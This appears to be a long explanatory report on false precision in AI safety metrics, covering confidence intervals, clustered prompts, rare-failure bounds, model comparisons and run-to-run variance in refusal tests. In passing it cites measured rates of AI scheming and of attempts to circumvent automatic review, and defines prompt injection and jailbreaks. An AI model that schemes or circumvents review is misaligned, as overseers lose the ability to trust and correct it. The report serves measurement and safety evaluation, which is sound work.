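# False precision in AI safety metrics and how it misleads decision makers

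## What false precision is and which safety numbers are at issue

False precision is stating a number more exactly than the measurement behind it justifies. It appears in opinion polls, medical journals and engineering reports. It matters in AI safety because developers and governments now base decisions on numbers such as safety test scores, the outputs of programs that screen conversations, and estimates of how capable a model is.

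As an example of false precision, suppose a developer sends a language model 300 prompts that ask for harmful help. The model gives harmless replies to 292 and harmful replies to 8. The developer divides 292 by 300 and publishes the claim that the model is "97.3% safe".

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reader may conclude from the results of red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. It borrows a comparison from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. The claim that 65 is more than 40 is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the new treatment would help other patients is inferential and needs statistics. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and it also depends on whether three-year survival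 is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

The count of 292 harmless replies to 300 test prompts describes the test result. The claim that the model would handle about 97% of similar prompts safely is an inference from that sample. Calling the model "safe" is a judgement about how it will behave in the world, which 300 test prompts support only weakly. The phrase "97.3% safe" combines all three, making the judgement look as exact as the count.

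A test of 300 prompts is too small to support a score reported to a tenth of a percentage point. Each prompt is worth a third of a point, so the test can register 97.0%, 97.3% or 97.7% but nothing in between. A writer for The Hospitalist, a medical publication, complained of the same habit in journal articles, where "14.6% agreed" meant 7 people out of 48. Random variation in which prompts were chosen adds much more uncertainty. After 8 failures in 300, the failure rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

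### A narrow sense and a wide one

In the narrow sense, false precision is a fault of reporting. A number has more digits than the measurement supports, or it appears with no statement of error, so readers trust every digit. Fallacy Files' *Overprecision*, an entry in an online catalogue of fallacies, quotes the mathematician John Allen Paulos on the "normal" body temperature of 98.6 °F. Wunderlich, the doctor behind the figure, averaged his measurements and sensibly rounded the result to 37 °C, which means somewhere between 36.5 and 37.5. Later users converted 37 to Fahrenheit and forgot the rounding. Converting the whole range would have given 97.7 to 99.5 °F, and millions of later measurements put the average at 98.2. The extra digit came from a routine calculation, much as extra digits do when 292 is divided by 300.

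Madsen Pirie's *How to Win Every Argument* uses the term more widely, for exact numbers attached to notions that have no exact measure, such as a claim that Scots are 63% more generous than the Welsh. A bigger survey would not fix this claim, because nobody has defined a unit of generosity. Safety has the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity score, a rating of how abusive a text is, that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but nobody knows whether users now encounter half as much abuse, because the scale has no established link to anything outside the test.

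Rounding the figure and adding a range of error fixes the narrow fault. Fixing the wide fault requires a more modest claim, such as "gave harmful help on 8 of 300 direct requests" instead of "safe".

AI safety results are often reported as single figures with no range of error. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed, reusable sets of test items) and found that 166 (79%) use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, typically with no range of error. Nearly all the benchmarks mention uncertainty somewhere, but usually in a disclaimer. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of ability. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That sample ends in 2024, but a smaller, newer review found a similar pattern.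 *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) covers fairness tests of AI hiring tools and reports that 21 of 28 results were single figures with no measure of variability.

### Precise, accurate, reliable, valid

So far "precision" has meant how exactly someone states a number. In measurement science, it is a property of the measurement itself. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the field's official definitions, defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements agree under specified conditions. If the developer runs the 300 prompts five times and counts 8, 7, 8, 9 and 8 failures, the test is fairly precise. False precision, then, is stating a number more exactly than the measurement supports.

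Accuracy is how close a measured value is to the true one, according to the official definition reprinted in *Small Bias Yes, High Accuracy No*, a glossary note for geochemists. If the model really fails 3% of such prompts, a result of 2.7% is quite accurate. Trueness, in JCGM's *measurement trueness* entry, is how close the average of an infinite series of repeated measurements is to a reference value. The entry connects trueness to systematic error, which is error in one direction that does not shrink as more data come in. Suppose the grader, the person or program that marks each answer safe or unsafe, overlooks half of the harmful answers. The developer could rerun the test a thousand times, and the average would still settle at half the real failure rate.

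Psychologists and social scientists use the terms reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, so it is similar to precision. Two graders who mark the same 300 answers separately and agree on 295 are reliable, even if both are too lenient. Validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately absurd rule that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would agree perfectly, but the score would have nothing to do with safety. A more realistic failure of validity is a test made up of blunt requests, when people who want harmful help from the model would disguise theirs.

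A precise estimate can therefore be wrong when a rough one is right. For example, two laboratories might test the same model, whose real failure rate on a certain kind of prompt is 5%. One uses 30,000 prompts and the grader that overlooks half of all failures, and reports 2.5%, give or take 0.2 points. The other has specialists read 100 answers, finds 5 failures, and reports a rate between 2% and 11%. A regulator with a limit of 4% would wrongly clear the model based on the first report, but would ask for more testing based on the second. The second report would still be nearly useless for ranking two similar models.

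Yu and colleagues find a mistake similar to the first laboratory's in published work. Many benchmarks report an average score with a spread that looks careful but covers only variation within the test. The ground truth for these scores is usually the output of an automated labeller or another language model, which has not been calibrated against harm in actual use.

### What a score is an estimate of

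The uncertainty in a score depends on the quantity it estimates, which statisticians call the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, shows that the same percentage can estimate two different quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items that resemble them. The two estimates may be similar, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to account for which items happened to be included in the test. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions.

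A safety metric could also estimate how often harmful replies reach people. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests on one benchmark, and that such requests made up about 5 in 10,000 queries in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the rate of unrefused requests by this frequency gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries. Both percentages rely on the same test result, but 2.2% is a share of self-harm requests and 0.001% is a share of all queries, so readers can't interpret either without knowing what it is a percentage of. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) says that organisations that use AI face a similar problem, because an "11% hallucination rate", the share of outputs in which a model makes things up, rarely comes with a statement of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions.

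Once the quantity being estimated is defined, a standard error or a confidence interval can describe the uncertainty in the estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the average of the estimates from many repeated measurements. For 8 failures in 300, it is a little under one percentage point, about nine times the 0.1-point step implied by the last digit of 97.3. A confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. That percentage describes the method, so a reader with only one range cannot tell whether it is among the 1 in 20 or so that miss the true value.

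In their usual form, both tools account only for sampling luck. A lenient grader shifts the estimate and the interval together, so a very large test gives a narrow interval around the wrong value. Chouldechova and colleagues say this is why they worry more about validity than sampling variation. The example of the two imaginary laboratories suggests they are right when the test is large, but with 300 prompts, sampling luck is still too large to ignore.

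### The numbers and the people who use them

Five kinds of number carry most of the weight in safety decisions.

| Number | What it is | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | The result of a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, often the share of items it passes | Developers, to decide on a release; buyers, to choose a product; journalists, to rank models |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed | Developers, to judge whether a safeguard works; buyers, to compare the risks of two systems |
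| Classifier probability | A risk classifier's score for how likely a text or conversation is to be harmful | Developers, to block a conversation, let it through or send it for review |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% | Regulators and forecasters, to judge how fast abilities are growing; journalists, to report it |
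| Expert risk estimate | A specialist's judgement of how likely a harm is, as a number or a word | Developers and regulators, to decide whether a risk is acceptable |

Figures similar to the invented "97.3% safe" appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a metric called "not_unsafe", a more careful label than "safe" because the metric covers only whether the output broke one of the company's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Robustness here means the share of these attacks that the model withstood. The sentence with those figures gives neither an interval nor the number of attacks, although the same card gives 95% intervals for its tests against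 a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). OpenAI also warns that it built its main set of safety prompts from difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A journalist who reported them as "the chance of a harmful answer" would be misstating what they measure.

Classifier outputs rarely reach the public, but they affect individual users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against cyber misuse on the public version of the model. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and whatever it flags goes to a second model. The filter uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Any such filter has to convert a graded score into a yes-or-no decision at some point.

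Buyers and journalists are furthest from the measurement and mostly see the headline figure. NIST lists procurers among the intended readers of its statistical report. Trivial differences can mislead these readers, as an old example in Fallacy Files shows. *Reader's Digest* had several cigarette brands tested and concluded that they were practically identical. Old Gold came lowest in the table by a trivial amount, and its maker advertised this across the United States until a court upheld an order to stop in 1950. A vendor could make the same use of a safety ranking in which the top models differ by half a point.

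Developers and regulators set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cyber ability it calls Critical, so it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its files and monitored all its activity. A threshold turns a measurement into a yes or no, so an error that would hardly matter far from the threshold can decide the outcome near it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack repeatability and precision. One reason for this weakness, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, is that test procedures often treat a model as if the same input always led to the same output. The agenda also says that better measurement should reduce the need for large safety margins and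 make thresholds easier to locate.

### Two hard cases

Anthropic's card gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The decimals are useless, but this apparent false precision is mostly harmless because the card also gives a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. Readers who check the interval can see that it contains the scores of two earlier models, 159.46 and 160.73. The interval also extends 7 points above the estimate and less than 4 below, a difference that rounding would have hidden. This matters for safety decisions because underestimating a model's ability is the dangerous error.

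Anthropic obtained the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so it reflects little besides the choice of benchmarks. Each end of the range depends on the two or three most extreme of those 100 results, so even the endpoint "158.20" is too exact. The full statement is still fair, but quoting 161.98 alone is false precision. The definition therefore has to apply to the digits and the stated error together.

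A round number can mislead more than one with many digits. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI help. The average answer was "on the order of 4x". METR, an outside organisation that tests advanced models and whose comments Anthropic prints in the later card, suspects that these self-reports were too high. A reader will probably take "4x" to mean something between 3.5 and 4.5, but the doubt is about whether people can judge their own speed-up at all. The words "on the order of" give some warning, and a summary that drops them makes the figure falsely precise.

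It also matters which quantity a number estimates. Anthropic estimated the effect on its overall pace of progress at less than 2x. A sustained doubling of that pace because of AI is one of the signs it looks for when judging whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anyone who mistook the staff's 4x for the effect on overall progress would conclude that the company was well past that doubling.

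## How much precision a test of a given size supports

If the developer had picked a different 300 prompts of the same kind, the model would probably have failed more or fewer than 8 of them. If the prompts are independent, how much the count varies from one set to another depends only on the failure rate and the number of prompts.

Score a harmful reply as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and let *p* be the model's true failure rate on such prompts. The average score is then *p*. A single score lies 1 − *p* above this average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total of *n* scores has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get a proportion divides the variance by *n*².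 The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true *p*, so the developer uses the observed rate, 8/300, and gets a standard error of 0.93 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts because *n* is under a square root.

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.8% to 4.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for tests of language models and suggests reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows.

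### Small tests and rare failures

Expert-written questions are expensive, so many specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulates such tests to check the textbook 95% confidence interval. The simulation uses 100 true accuracies picked at random between 0 and 1, with 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower on smaller tests.

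The method breaks down completely when a model passes or fails every question. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so 20 correct answers out of 20 would imply that the model is never wrong. Safety tests are prone to this because good models seldom fail. A model with a true failure rate of 2.7% will pass all 100 prompts in a test about one time in 15, and the textbook method will then give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

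Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that stayed close to 95% at every size. One is a Bayesian interval, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand and updates on the results. The other is the Wilson interval, which contains every failure rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives

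$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. For 8 failures in 300, the interval runs from 1.4% to 5.2%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for tests with thousands of questions and disagree with Miller only about smaller tests. They decline to say how large a test must be for the method to be safe. With 300 prompts, the textbook and Wilson intervals are similar, but the textbook interval is lower at both ends, which makes the model look safer. A regulator who required the whole interval to be below 5% would clear the model using the textbook interval but hold it back using the Wilson interval.

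The Wilson interval for the rate of harmless replies is 94.8% to 98.6%. So the 9 in "97.3%" is reliable, the 7 could easily be a 5 or an 8, and the 3 carries no information about the model's true rate. The developer would need about 4,000 prompts to estimate the rate to within half a point, and about 400,000 to justify the digit after the decimal point.

### Prompts that share a template

So far we have assumed that the 300 prompts are independent, but few developers write 300 unrelated prompts. Suppose the team wrote 60 templates and paraphrased each to get 5 versions. A model that fails on one version will often fail on the others, so a fifth version adds less information than a new template would.

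Miller adapts a formula from the social sciences for questions that come in groups, or clusters. For pass/fail scores it amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

where *D* with the subscript *c* is the number of failures in cluster *c* minus the number expected if every cluster had the average failure rate. With 5 prompts per template, the expected number is about 0.13. Because of the squaring, failures concentrated in a few clusters raise the error more than failures spread over many. If the 8 failures came from 8 different templates, the formula gives a standard error of 0.88 points, about the same as before. If they came from 2 templates with 4 failures each, it gives 1.85 points, twice as much. A report of "8 out of 300" would look the same in both cases.

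Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages. The last column below shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
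|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth about a third as many independent ones.

When planning a test, you can estimate how much clustering increases the variance by using the design effect, a shortcut from survey research. If each cluster has *m* prompts and scores within a cluster have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 5 paraphrases per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 300 prompts give as much precision as 100 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the failure rate then widens from 1.4–5.2% to about 0.9–8.0%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) cautions that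 putting an effective size into an interval formula is only a first approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which varies from test to test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same school maths template, for one small model. Programming tasks from the same software repository had a typical correlation of about 0.04. The developer's 300 prompts would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones at a correlation of 0.74, or 260 at 0.04. Paraphrases of a harmful request seem closer to the maths variants, but neither of Qiu's tests measures safety, so the developer would have to estimate the correlation from its own results.

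Qiu also showed that an ordinary 95% interval can be far too narrow when problems share templates. He repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a large pool, using either 100 templates or 10. The typical spread of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10, but the interval was about equally wide in both cases. With 10 templates, it contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised that share to 85%, still below 95% because 10 templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu reached about 93% by using separate pilot data to estimate the correlation between problems from the same template and widening the interval to match.

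More paraphrases would hardly help the developer. With a correlation of 0.5, 60 templates can never give more precision than 120 independent prompts, however many versions of each the team writes. Adding new templates would improve precision more.

Kaur gives a real example similar to the invented one. According to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The interval therefore applies to the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, and nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses that are harmful.

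### What zero failures show

Suppose the model had failed none of the 300 prompts. The probability that a model with failure rate *p* passes all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate, which is almost exactly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 prompts the limit is 1%. If clustering means the prompts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit is roughly 3%.

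Kaur applies the rule to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 5,700 harmful replies. The largest test in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, so its limit is 0.14%.

These limits are adequate for common, mild failures. But when a failure is severe, such as real help with a biological weapon, even one in 10,000 attempts might be unacceptable. A model with that failure rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 95% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 independent prompts to cut that chance to 5%, and about 300,000 if the failure rate were one in 100,000.

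Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. A clean result can be strong evidence about frequent harms but almost none about rare ones. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. Zero failures on AdvBench should shift the odds towards 0.5% by a factor of about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

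The calculation also requires independent trials. Kaur would count a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each attack to the model's last reply. Another trial has to start from scratch, with a different expert or at least no memory of the previous attempt. Counting every attack as a trial would make the limit look far tighter than it is.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) states that "Zero is not a rate". It cites a study of scheming that found no cases of a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0% for attempts to circumvent an automatic review. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 2,800 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.11%. Readers can't calculate a similar limit for the 0.0% figure unless they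 also know the number of runs.

Reichherzer and colleagues studied a small model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing passwords. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, either before or after extra training to make the code safer, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had worked. Measuring the failure rate directly took a few hundred thousand runs. Their alternative method, which needs fewer runs, reverses and exaggerates the effect of the training until failures become common, measures the rate there, and extrapolates back. In 37 of 41 cases, its estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs access to the model from before and after the training, so developers can use it more easily than outside testers. An estimate that may be off by a factor of three is imprecise by ordinary standards, but for a rate near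 one in 100,000 it is much more informative than a count of zero.

### The fixed test and the wider population

All these intervals treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, so they are intervals for accuracy across that population. Keller and colleagues at NIST call this generalized accuracy and distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the items in the test.

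Accuracy on a fixed test and generalized accuracy need different uncertainty intervals. Results vary because prompts differ in difficulty and because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. An interval for generalized accuracy has to account for both, but one for the fixed test can ignore the choice of prompts, since they would be the same if the test were repeated.

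In the running example, the model might always fail on the same 8 prompts and never on the other 292. Its failure rate on the fixed test is then exactly 8/300, with no uncertainty, and "97.3%" is a fair description of these 300 prompts. The interval for all similar prompts is still 1.4% to 5.2%. At the other extreme, each prompt might have a 2.7% chance of making the model fail. The choice of prompts then makes no difference, and the interval for the fixed test is the same as the interval for all similar prompts. A single run can't distinguish these cases, because both produce about 8 failures.

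Keller and colleagues compared methods on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The common approach, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because they included variation from choosing questions, even though the questions were fixed.

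Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields and estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes a related Bayesian method that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute developed for tests with several levels of grouping.

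Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. In the NIST study, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the AI models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wants a more precise score on that task should therefore add new questions. For the logic task, collecting repeated answers to the existing questions would help more.

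The appropriate measure of accuracy depends on the decision. A developer checking whether an update still blocks 300 known attacks needs only benchmark accuracy. A claim that a model is safe to release is about prompts that nobody has written yet, so it needs the wider interval.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model fails 16 of the same 300 prompts, making it "94.7% safe". The gap is 2.7 points. If the developer treats the two results as independent and adds their variances, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. The 95% interval then runs from −0.5 to 5.8 points, which includes zero, so the models could be equally safe.

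This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same prompts. If certain prompts are hard for every model, the two scores rise and fall together, and part of the uncertainty cancels out:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, Cov(*A*,*B*), measures how strongly the scores move together. Suppose that 6 prompts defeat both models, 2 defeat only the first and 10 defeat only the rival. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.1 points, and the interval becomes 0.4 to 4.9 points. Because these counts are small, it is safer to use an exact calculation, which considers only the 12 prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to defeat either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen 3.9% of the time. The paired comparison gives moderate evidence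 that the first model is safer on prompts like these, if the prompts are independent.

Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision because it needs no extra testing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the gain across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two mid-scoring models must typically differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Readers who see only the headline scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single model's score. But doing the paired calculation properly requires the result for each item, which public reports often leave out.

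Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes large tests. In Miller's example, which uses plausible made-up figures, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Safety improvements can be much smaller in absolute terms. Kaur calculates that an unpaired comparison needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the chance is 23%, so a developer who halved its model's failure rate from 1% would usually fail to detect the improvement.

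### Comparing many models

A leaderboard of nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine models were equally good, a 5% test on each pair would still produce about two false differences on average. Holm's correction guards against this. The analyst calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. The smallest p-value has to be below 5% divided by 36, the next below 5% divided by 35, and so on until one fails. That gap and all the remaining ones then count as unproven.

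In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied this correction to nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result illustrates how to read a leaderboard but has no bearing on today's ranking.

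Each of the three gaps is a little over two standard errors wide, so each would have passed a 5% test on its own. They are inconclusive only after correcting for 36 comparisons. Chandrahas had no results for individual questions, so he could not pair them. Since pairing usually makes a comparison more sensitive, he treats three as an upper limit on the number of inconclusive gaps. That limit holds if the questions are independent, but clustering could raise the number.

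*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compared nine current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 160 accounting tasks. It had item-level results and used paired differences, which compare two models' scores on the same tasks. It also used a milder correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps declared real. Only two of the eight pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were indistinguishable. The test had about a ninetieth as many questions as MMLU but separated its models about as well, helped by pairing, partial credit for each task and larger gaps between the models. However, the 160 tasks come from 10 fictional companies, and the published confidence intervals treat every task as independent. If some models handle certain companies' books better than others, those intervals are too narrow.

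A buyer who picks the top model in a ranking needs a further safeguard, because picking the top scorer favours models that were lucky. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives intervals for the ranks themselves, such as "between 2nd and 5th", and widens them so that they hold for all the models at once, whichever one the buyer picks. When the researchers treated accuracy gaps of up to 2 points as too small to matter, ranks that had looked clearly separate overlapped.

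## How scores vary with runs, seeds, prompts and settings

If the developer sends the same 300 prompts to the same model again, it may count 6 or 11 failures instead of 8. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and harmful help in the next. The Wilson interval of 1.4% to 5.2% accounts for this randomness, which varies from prompt to prompt and so adds to the scatter of the scores. The interval does not cover anything that affects a whole run at once, such as the prompt format or model settings.

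### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. At a temperature setting of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so changing the seed changes the draws. The first few words of a reply often determine whether it is a refusal, so a different draw there can reverse the result.

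Most research on this variation tests ability, but Larsen (2025) studied refusals in *The Instability of Safety*. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds at each. A grading model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests got different labels on different seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the range was 5% to 12%.

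Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as refusal. For one model at temperature 0, the grader alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes, since it gave different labels to five identical replies. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while the 15 requests about self-harm nearly always got the same label. A test made up of borderline requests will therefore vary more than one made up of blatant ones.

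For one of the models at temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority of five answers only 90.3% of the time. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. That is true for individual prompts, but the overall failure rate is steadier because many of the errors cancel out. The majority is also a poor standard for safety, because a request that gets harmful help two times in five counts as safe, yet a user who keeps asking will soon get the help. Among the 454 pairs of model and request with at least one compliant reply, the median expected number of attempts before the first such reply was 2.

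Scores vary most on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, 20 times each on three sets of maths problems. One set, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The paper gives the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent pass/fail problems can't be much above 9 points. The paper's results table, based on ten runs per model, mostly shows standard deviations of 3 to 9 points for reasoning models on AIME'24 and under 2 on a set of 500 problems.

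Some published gains have not held up when tests were run repeatedly. The makers of OpenRS, a family of models with extra training in mathematics, reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the original model on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME'24, the original scored 28.7% and the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model with extra training, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as AIME'24.

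### How many repeats are worth running

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part between questions and a part within them. Let *x* be a prompt's own failure rate over many answers, and let *σ*² be the variance of single answers to that prompt. If the tester collects *K* answers to each of *n* prompts, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

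The first term reflects how much prompts differ from one another, and the second reflects the average randomness of the answers to a given prompt. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding answers per prompt reduces only the second.

Suppose that 16 of the developer's 300 prompts each have a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply and the other 284 never do. The average count is then 8, and about four runs in five give between 6 and 10. The two parts of the variance are nearly equal, so repeats help at first and then stop helping:

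| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 300 | unlimited | 0.65 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.66 |

Doubling the number of prompts works about as well as repeating the original 300 forever. But a good new prompt may need an expert, while another answer costs only computing time and grading. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the smallest error when

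$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of another answer}}}$$

If a new prompt costs 25 times as much as another answer, the developer should collect about five answers to each prompt.

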